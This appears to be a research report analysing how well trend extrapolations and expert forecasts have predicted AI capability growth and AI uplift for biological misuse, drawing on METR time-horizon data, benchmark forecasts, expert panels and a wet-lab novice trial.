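METR plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fits an exponential curve, which assumes a constant doubling time. It found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It decided against a curve that eventually levels off because it had seen no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve also looks exponential, and small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

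A model's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. A two-hour horizon means an average success rate of 50% on two-hour tasks, but the rate varies widely between tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a capable newcomer to the job, such as a freelance contractor, and an employee who already knows the software would be quicker.

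Projecting the trend takes one line of arithmetic:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

Suppose the best model has a horizon of five hours, and a developer believes that serious danger begins with projects that take an expert 80 hours. That threshold is 16 times the current horizon, or four doublings away. A model will reach it in 16 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and in 28 months if it doubles every seven. Both doubling times are plausible, because METR first estimated seven months, for 2019 to 2025, and later estimated a little over four months for the period since 2023.

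### How much depends on the trend window

METR revised its estimates in January 2026 after adding tasks and removing flawed ones. The doubling times in its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) depend heavily on where the trend begins. The last two columns below are calculated from these doubling times.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to grow 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold | 26 months |
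| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 17 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 12 months |

METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which puts a 16-fold increase 14 to 21 months away. Fitting the trend to a different period moves the date by 14 months, twice the width of that range. The interval also excludes both of the other doubling times. It measures uncertainty in the slope assuming 2023 is the right place to start, and doesn't include uncertainty about that choice.

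There are reasonable arguments for each window. The longest has the most data, but using it assumes that the small models of 2019 and the reasoning models of 2025 belong to one continuous process. The shortest best describes current training methods, but it contains few models, and METR did not publish an interval for it. A forecaster who picks a window after seeing all three results is largely picking the forecast. For the hypothetical developer, a forecast of 12 to 26 months would reflect the evidence better than 17 months with an error bar.

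The measured trend also depends on the selection of tasks. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. On the new tasks, the estimated horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR had doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

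ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human completion times could affect METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the slope of the trend line, but it does change when the line reaches a fixed threshold. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which would move that date by about five months at a four-month doubling time. The slope could also be wrong if METR used stronger professionals for harder tasks, because it would then have underestimated the length of those tasks more than others. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

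A deeper difficulty is that doubling the length of a task does not always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a constant increase in difficulty. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

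Time horizons grew faster after February 2025, when Fithian's analysis implies that growth should have become harder. By METR's revised figures, the best horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every six months. Some of that growth may have come easily, since most of it was in the range where the analysis implies growth is easier. The best horizon then doubled in less than four months on average, reaching 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Underlying ability may therefore have accelerated more than time horizons did.

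### Combining many benchmarks into one index

METR's tasks are mostly about software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes a broader approach with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. It uses *item response theory*, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a:

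expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−a(C − D))

A computer finds the capabilities (C), difficulties (D) and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. No model has to be run on every benchmark, so when one becomes too easy, a harder one can replace it without breaking the series, provided some models have been run on both.

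Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that the company withheld from general release, describes a test of whether progress was speeding up. Anthropic built its own capability score from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It took each Anthropic model that beat the company's previous best score, split these models at a chosen date and fitted a straight line to each part. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which of three dates Anthropic chose.

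All three calculations showed that progress had sped up, but "nearly twice as fast" and "more than four times as fast" would lead to very different forecasts. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model precisely, and the ratio also depended on which ones Anthropic included. In the same document, Anthropic calls the search for acceleration in performance trends "highly noisy and backward-looking". It is backward-looking because the slope of the trend up to a model reflects the work that went into building that model, and can't show how much the model will speed up work on its successors.

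A real change in the trend can stay hidden for months. Suppose the doubling time of the time horizon drops from seven months to four. After four months, the horizon has doubled, whereas on the old trend it would have grown by about half, so it is only 1.35 times what the old trend predicts. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extended to 2.3 times the central estimate. At that level of precision, a single measurement couldn't rule out the old trend until nearly a year after the change. Measuring several models on the same tasks would reveal the change sooner, because the measurements share some errors, but a developer may well have released two or three of those models by then.

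Anthropic did not know in April whether the faster pace would last, but it apparently did. METR examined Anthropic's progress from the inside in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, capabilities had advanced at about twice the rate of the previous year and a half, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, whereas in April Anthropic had attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers. Outsiders cannot easily judge the matter because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

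Although capability trends are noisy, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes that a break in the trend should itself count as a threshold for AI that automates AI research. An evaluator would choose a measure of progress, establish its normal rate and check whether a new model departs from that rate. For biology and cyber, the paper proposes estimating expected harm instead.

A general index may not describe the abilities that matter for misuse. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in those fields, which makes it easy to train models by *reinforcement learning*, a method that rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, a machine-learning test without external tools, though it had too little early data to be sure.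 Hacking exercises resemble programming because a computer can usually tell whether an attempt worked. A computer usually can't do this for laboratory biology, so a forecaster who applies a software doubling time to it is assuming something these data don't support.

### How the projections fared

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast the benchmark scores that AI models would reach by January 2026. They extended the trend in Elo ratings over time and converted the predicted ratings into scores. For each of two benchmarks, they gave a cautious forecast for models in a simple set-up and a higher one for models whose users had worked hard on prompts and tools.

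The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, were 54% with a simple set-up and 87% with strong elicitation. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, about six points below the higher forecast and 27 points above the lower one.

The forecasts were less accurate for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Models were expected to score 55% in the simple set-up and 66% with strong elicitation in January 2026, and to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved every exercise it attempted, ten times out of ten. An S-shaped curve through the 66% and 90% forecasts gives only about 75% for that month. Anthropic had left out five of the 40 exercises for technical reasons, but the model would have scored 87.5% even if it had failed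 all five.

The forecast was therefore further off in the field closer to misuse, where it was too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because their method did not account for models that spend more computing power on reasoning before they answer. They also forecast when AI agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. Their best guess was December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which was so wide that almost no outcome could have contradicted it.

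Time-horizon projections also turned out too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, published forecasts for the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by December 2026. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Growth of that size should have taken about eight months on the trend since 2019, and nearly four even on the trend since 2024.

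That comparison is less damning than it looks, because the 95% interval for the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean the model had barely improved on its predecessor, while the high end is three times the projection for the end of the year. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The end-of-year projection was above that limit, so METR could not have checked it properly without harder tasks.

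On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version of its evaluations, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and write that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities have continued to grow exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

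Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the projections greatly overstate what models can do in real work. He compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons projected from the ECI were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He adds that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than projected.

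Some gap is to be expected. METR reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, and company staff have knowledge of their projects that METR's contractors lack. Even if the gap stays constant, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would push the projected date back by 20 months if the doubling time is four months, and by nearly three years if it is seven. If the gap is growing, as Naam believes, the doubling time is also longer for real work than on benchmarks. How much this matters for misuse depends on whether the dangerous task is more like a benchmark, with a clear goal and quick feedback, or more like ordinary research.

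### Common causes of failure

*Saturation* occurs when models get nearly everything right on a test, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. Because scores follow an S-shaped curve, going from 97% to 99% requires slightly more improvement in underlying ability than going from 50% to 73%. Yet on Cybench's 40 exercises, two percentage points is less than one exercise, and a single marking error could hide it. Anthropic found that it had marked some correct Cybench answers as wrong. Its tests for automated AI research had a similar problem. The company had used them to show that models fell short of dangerous levels, but Mythos Preview, like its immediate predecessors, exceeded the human thresholds. Exceeding them didn't show that a model had reached the danger level, but it meant the tests could no longer rule that out.

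*Changes in training method* can alter the slope of a trend. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models that had improved through larger training runs on text. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, drew much of its ability from reasoning at length before answering, and later models have taken the same approach. Forecasters may see such a change coming and still misjudge its effect. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonable arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would raise the time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. The time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 in 2024, so progress had accelerated, but not by as much as those arguments predicted.

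*Uneven elicitation* affects both the height of a trend and its slope. In tests by Pimpale and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified with a simple set of tools. Another team got 62.2% from the same model with a more elaborate set-up. This difference alone moved the date at which Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach 90% from March 2026, with the elaborate set-up, to January 2028, with the simple tools. If testers also get better at eliciting performance each year, the trend will include their progress as well as the models' progress.

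Too little elicitation probably contributed to the poor Cybench forecast. The cautious and higher forecasts were only 11 points apart for Cybench, compared with 33 for SWE-bench Verified. Pimpale and colleagues thought the gap was smaller for Cybench because far fewer people had tried to get good results on it. The higher forecast was therefore based on scores that understated what models could already do. The same could happen in biology, since few people outside AI laboratories work on getting better answers about virology, while many companies compete for the best score in programming.

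Using more computing power during a test can also raise a model's score. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview was still improving on cyber tasks when it reached their limit on how much text it could process. Their results are therefore a minimum, and a determined user with a larger budget might do better.

### Are abrupt gains real?

Smooth extrapolation would fail most dangerously if models could gain an ability suddenly. In 2022, Srivastava and colleagues noticed that models scored close to zero on some language tasks until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues described other cases that year and called them emergent abilities. A long run of scores near zero gives a forecaster almost nothing to fit a curve to, and it could easily be mistaken for evidence of safety.

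Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets a mark only if all ten are right, and mistakes on different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Its skill on each step improves gradually, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. If the researcher gives marks for individual steps, the jump disappears.

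This explanation is convincing for many benchmarks, but it offers only limited reassurance about misuse. Someone who needs all ten steps to work gets nothing for completing nine, so the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one, and the sudden gain is real even though its cause was gradual. The main outcome of the Active Site trial, completing all three core tasks, was also all-or-nothing. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, forecasters may be able to predict a jump from partial scores, but someone has to identify the right steps and measure them before the jump happens.

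Predictions are also much better for average performance than for particular tasks. Owen (2024), as summarised by Pimpale and colleagues, found that computing power predicted models' combined performance on a large collection of language tests, but not their performance on individual tests. A smooth average can hide sudden gains on some tasks. Capability thresholds usually concern a few specific abilities, so a steady overall trend is weak evidence that none of those abilities will change abruptly.

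Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview include both patterns. On CyberGym, a benchmark of more than 1,500 known software flaws, the score rose from 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.83, a substantial but unremarkable step. A forecaster who tracked only CyberGym would have missed a larger change in another Anthropic test, which measured whether models could turn since-repaired flaws in a web browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded reliably.

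The two early successes show the value of testing a model many times. Five attempts would very probably have produced no successes, and the ability would later have seemed to appear suddenly. A success rate below 1% is a useful warning that a model can sometimes do the task, but it is not enough to predict whether the next model will succeed 5% of the time or 80%.

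## How accurate have expert forecasts of capability and uplift been?

Researchers ask people for forecasts because there is no series of comparable laboratory trials to extrapolate from, and large biological attacks are too rare to show a trend. Specialists and skilled forecasters underestimated capability, expecting AI models to match top virologists on a written test years later than they did. They also overestimated uplift, expecting the models to help novices in the laboratory far more than the Active Site trial found.

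### How researchers elicit forecasts

*Expert elicitation* means collecting experts' judgements in a structured way and combining them into probabilities. The questions have to be precise enough to score later. "Will a model outscore the best of five teams of virologists on this test before 2030?" is precise enough because it specifies the test, the human comparison and the date, whereas "Will AI make bioterrorism easier?" is too vague.

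Researchers usually report the median answer, which a few extreme respondents cannot move much, along with the range that contains the middle half of the answers. That range measures how much respondents disagree, so it can be narrow even if they are all wrong.

Panels often combine subject specialists with *superforecasters*, people who have predicted other events unusually well. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Their record is mainly in geopolitics and may not carry over to AI or virology.

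Many questions about misuse are conditional. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives an example from politics, asking how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends conditional questions for decision-makers, because knowing only that an event has a 20% chance of happening gives them little idea whether anything they do would change it.

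Conditional forecasts are easy to misread, though, because they do not show whether the condition itself would cause the change in risk. An expert who learns that a model has passed a virology test might raise their risk estimate because the model's knowledge would help attackers, or because the score suggests that AI in general is progressing faster than expected.

Alexander reports that AI models now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) were divided on using AI models to simulate expert panels. Some worried that the method was new and unvalidated, but there was also strong interest in testing whether it could substitute for human experts.

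### A threshold crossed years early

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute released *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which it called the largest study of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. The panel consisted of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then re-estimated it for each of thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a specified level of ability by early 2026.

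The experts' median estimate of the risk was 0.3% for the year, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in virology experiments.

For any one person, such estimates have to fit together:

overall risk = p × (risk if the condition is met) + (1 − p) × (risk if it is not)

Here p is the probability that the condition will be met. Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.3% and the conditional risk at 1.5% cannot consistently put p above 20%, because p × 1.5% would then exceed 0.3%. This limit need not hold exactly for group medians, but the panel clearly thought the condition was unlikely to be met so soon. Most participants did not expect a model to match the top team until after 2030.

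The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, to measure how well teams of virologists scored. They found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team in April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than most of the panel expected. Models had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was now five times as high as they had thought. But when the institute surveyed a different panel after August 2025, the median for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The new respondents may not have known about o3's result, may have been less worried in general, or may have decided that a model could pass the test without being especially dangerous. Whatever the reason, the 1.5% figure is a poor estimate of current risk, even though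 its condition has been met.

The first panel's own answers also give a reason for doubt. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. This was slightly lower than the estimate based on a test score, even though the ability to synthesise the virus is much closer to actual harm. The medians may be too imprecise to rank, but experts who distinguished sharply between test performance and practical ability should have put the risk clearly higher for practical ability.

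The panel thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make the virus, the median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if two sets of measures were in place, a drop of about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. AI companies would have to keep the weights of their leading models private and protect the models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA would have to screen customers and orders. The lower forecast assumes both sets of measures, so it is little reassurance about models whose weights anyone can download.

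Waiting to see what happens is not a way to check the risk estimates. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the true annual risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so that outcome would favour the lower estimate by only 1.13 to 1. Forecasts of test scores and trial results can be checked within a year or two, so they provide nearly all the evidence about how good these forecasters are.

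### The wider record on test scores

Forecasters have made mistakes similar to the one about the virology test. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four AI outcomes: three benchmark scores and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, specialists had given these outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad result, which AI achieved in July 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

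Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The group's median forecasts were considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that they beat the formula.

People who follow AI closely have done better. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. Many of them were early in AI careers and expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median forecasts with the results.

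| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The largest error was again on Cybench, where the trend-based forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues had also been too low. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and found that some had not extended the existing trend, while others had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Forecasting published scores therefore partly involves predicting what companies will choose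 to publish.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a later review, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of developments and found that forecasts had continued to lag behind progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd's own projections from March 2025 were also too slow. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and by a small margin.

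### Predicting the laboratory trial

The Active Site trial let forecasters predict uplift itself. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the Forecasting Research Institute. Before learning the results, respondents predicted what share of novices in each trial group would complete all three core tasks. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

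| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

Respondents were most clearly wrong about the novices with models. If the forecast rate of 27% had been correct, about 21 of the 77 would have finished, and the chance of four or fewer finishing would have been about one in a million. The forecast for the internet-only group missed by much less. At a true rate of 12%, five or fewer of the 76 novices in that group would finish about 9% of the time.

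The predicted ratio of success rates with and without models was more consistent with the trial than the predicted rates themselves. The two overall medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial did not rule out the proportional benefit that forecasters expected. It did count against the expected gain, which was 15 percentage points for the whole sample, because the trial's counts imply an interval from about 10 points worse with models to 7 points better. Estimating how many more people could complete the work requires the gain in points, and the forecast of that gain was much too high.

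How accurate the virologists were depends on the measure. The success levels they predicted were the furthest from the results, but their implied uplift ratio, 1.3, was the closest. That ratio also approximately matches the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks by pooling data from the whole trial. The virologists seem to have badly overestimated what novices could do in a laboratory, while expecting models to make only a moderate difference.

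Superforecasters forecast the levels most accurately, but this is weak evidence that they understand laboratory uplift better. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, although the ranking held in more than 75% of simulated samples drawn from the same data. Superforecasters were also the less accurate group in forecasting AI progress in the 2022 tournament. A general habit of expecting little change would explain both results, because such forecasts are more accurate when less changes.

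Collecting predictions before anyone knew the result was valuable regardless of whose were closest, because otherwise people could have claimed afterwards that they had expected a null result. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), adds that specialists had disagreed strongly about how many novices would succeed even without AI, a baseline the trial then measured.

### How the result changed estimates of risk

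Parry and colleagues also asked about the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The question included accidental releases, so it is not purely a forecast of misuse. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That drop is uncertain because, according to a footnote, the median can differ by the same amount depending on whether the analysis includes all 77 people or only the 65. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

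A modest revision was reasonable because a trial of novices working alone provides no evidence about accidents in professional laboratories and little about trained people or groups. For the same reason, a forecaster who put the risk at 0.005% and one who put it at 1% could both accept the surprising result and still disagree almost as much as before.

The respondents then considered a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, and to 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded with models. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would therefore slightly more than double the estimated risk, whereas a high score on a written test had multiplied it by five in the July 2025 study. The comparison is rough because different people answered the two surveys, but one would expect the laboratory result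 to raise the estimate more. The second panel may have learned from the trial to think harder about the steps between a capability and an outbreak.

After seeing the result, respondents expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The middle half of the answers for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%. Seeing the result and one another's answers may have made their forecasts more similar. In a group of 77, only a result of five finishers (6.5%) would fall inside that range. If the true rate were 7%, chance alone could produce anything from about two to ten finishers, so the respondents' agreement does not mean that anyone could predict the outcome that precisely.

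These forecasts also assume slow improvement, with the success rate roughly doubling in five years. Some evidence already suggests that this pace is too slow. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that incorrect advice from the models may explain part of the trial's low uplift and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. However, the participants who were misled might still have failed at the practical work with better advice.

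### How firm is the pattern?

Together, the two studies suggest that forecasters underestimate how quickly models will pass tests and overestimate how much those models will help in a laboratory. Besides the July 2025 study, the 2022 tournament, Todd's review and the time-horizon forecasts also support the first finding. But forecasters do not always underestimate progress on tests. The results for 2025 were mixed, and the tendency was weaker among people who followed AI closely.

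The second part depends on a single trial. All 77 forecasters were predicting the same event, so their shared error counts more like one mistake than 77. Only nine novices finished. Some of the error came from misjudging novices rather than AI, because the median forecast for the internet-only group was nearly twice the actual rate. Active Site's own pilot simulations were even further off than the forecasters, which suggests the tasks were unusually hard to judge in advance.

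The two errors may also have a common source. Respondents made their laboratory forecasts after o3 had matched the best team of virologists. If they assumed that practical help rises with test scores, o3's high score would have led them to expect a large effect in the laboratory. On this explanation, they misjudged how closely practical help follows test scores, and a later panel that knows the trial's result could easily make the opposite mistake by expecting too little help from a high-scoring model. I would not apply a fixed correction based on this pattern, such as halving every forecast of uplift.

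### Forecasts of threshold dates

The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would report that a model had reached "high" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by the end of 2025. Under the company's 2023 rules, a model could qualify by giving meaningfully better help that would enable anyone with basic training to create such a threat. The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and the organisers eventually marked it as having happened. Forecasters gave a 60% chance to a rise from "low" to "medium" risk in cyber and a 65% chance to the same rise in model autonomy, and both happened.

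A single 30% forecast is not wrong just because the event occurs. Such forecasts can be compared by their *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), with lower scores being better. The three forecasts score 0.49, 0.16 and 0.12, an average of 0.26, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. These scores show no sign of forecasting skill, though three questions are too few to judge anyone's.

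The biological question was also hard to score. OpenAI changed its framework during the year, and *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, an earlier check on the survey, had treated the question as impossible to resolve. Epoch AI concludes from the final outcome that forecasters underestimated uplift, and cites the July 2025 study in support. But that study showed that people had underestimated a test score, and the survey question was about how a company classified its own model. Neither measured how much people achieved with a model's help. The Active Site trial did measure this, and forecasters overestimated the uplift it found.

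In April 2025, OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross its threshold soon. According to the survey, they did so within the year. OpenAI had an advantage over outside forecasters because it could test unreleased models and it decided when the threshold had been crossed.

Amodei's 2023 testimony is harder to score because he gave no probability. A "substantial risk" that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years could mean 10% or 60%. But his dates look better than the 2025 panel's. He pointed to 2025 and 2026, and models matched top virologists on a demanding test in April 2025. Most of the panel, though asked much later than Amodei's testimony, had expected this to happen only after 2030.

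The full capability claim was about more than test scores. The Active Site trial took place at the early end of his two-to-three-year window and used models without their usual safety classifiers, which is close to the unguarded condition he described. Those models still gave novices wrong advice on an essential step, so they had not filled in everything. Models from 2026 no longer make some of those errors, so the claim is closer to being true but still not established.

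His claim that such models would greatly widen the range of people able to mount a large attack has much less evidence behind it. The trial is evidence against a large effect, but only for novices working alone with mid-2025 models. The absence of an attack would not refute his forecast, which was about models without safeguards. His better record on capability does not make the attack claim much more credible, because accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament barely correlated with people's views on long-term risks.

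## Does uplift rise as models improve?

People who base warnings on capability trends assume that users will achieve more as models score higher. A direct test would repeat one laboratory trial with several generations of models, keeping the task, the type of participant and the comparison group the same. Nobody has published such a series. The closest substitutes are a reanalysis of the Active Site trial, which traces where participants went wrong, and the exercises that Anthropic has run on its own models since 2025.

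### Where the Active Site participants went wrong

Some people thought the trial's null result confirmed that laboratory work depends on practical skill that a chatbot cannot supply, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were too weak. To find out which explanation fitted better, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, compared the participants' conversations with the models to their laboratory notebooks.

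The DNA assembly task came first. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and choose a method of joining them. They could do all of this on a computer, so one would expect a language model to be most useful at this stage.

In the original count, 60 of the 77 people with models got as far as requesting materials, and 56 of those 60 requested the right ones. Only 12, about one in five, then assembled the DNA correctly. Those figures look like strong evidence that practical skill was the obstacle.

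But the original count treated a request as correct if it included the right pieces, and many participants had also asked for several others. Rodriguez and colleagues instead checked what each person used in their final attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong pieces, and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method.

| People with models | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
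| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made a workable choice | 56 | 29 |
| Assembled the DNA | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after a workable choice | 21% | 41% |

More than half of those who reached this step therefore began lab work with a plan that could not succeed. The models had often given them wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models avoid several of those mistakes and also handle badly written questions much better, which matters because novices write many of them.

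Suppose a better model had led all 60 people to a workable choice. If the 31 who went wrong had then done as well at the bench as the other 29, about 25 people would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. That would have raised the whole group's success rate from 16% to 32%, compared with 18% for the group with only the internet. The 32% figure is the optimistic end of the range, because the 29 who chose correctly despite poor advice were probably more careful or more capable than the other 31, who might have done worse at the bench. If none of the 31 could have managed the practical work, the total would have stayed at 12.

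The reanalysis supports a forecast of greater uplift because it found that novices often made bad choices of this kind, which a better model could prevent. It doesn't measure the increase, because nobody has given the 2026 models to novices in a laboratory. A novice who receives better advice may misunderstand it or make a new mistake later. The calculation also leaves out the comparison group.

### Anthropic's trials, model by model

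Anthropic has tested successive models on people more often than any other developer, and it publishes the results in *system cards*, which describe each new model's abilities and risks. In May 2025, it reported that participants who used Claude Opus 4 in a bioweapons planning exercise scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the 25% average for participants with only the internet.

The company later adopted a harder exercise. Biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a demanding virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would have made the procedure fail. Anthropic gives the results for three models in its card for Claude Mythos Preview.

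| Model | Participants with the model | Days allowed for the 16 hours | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |

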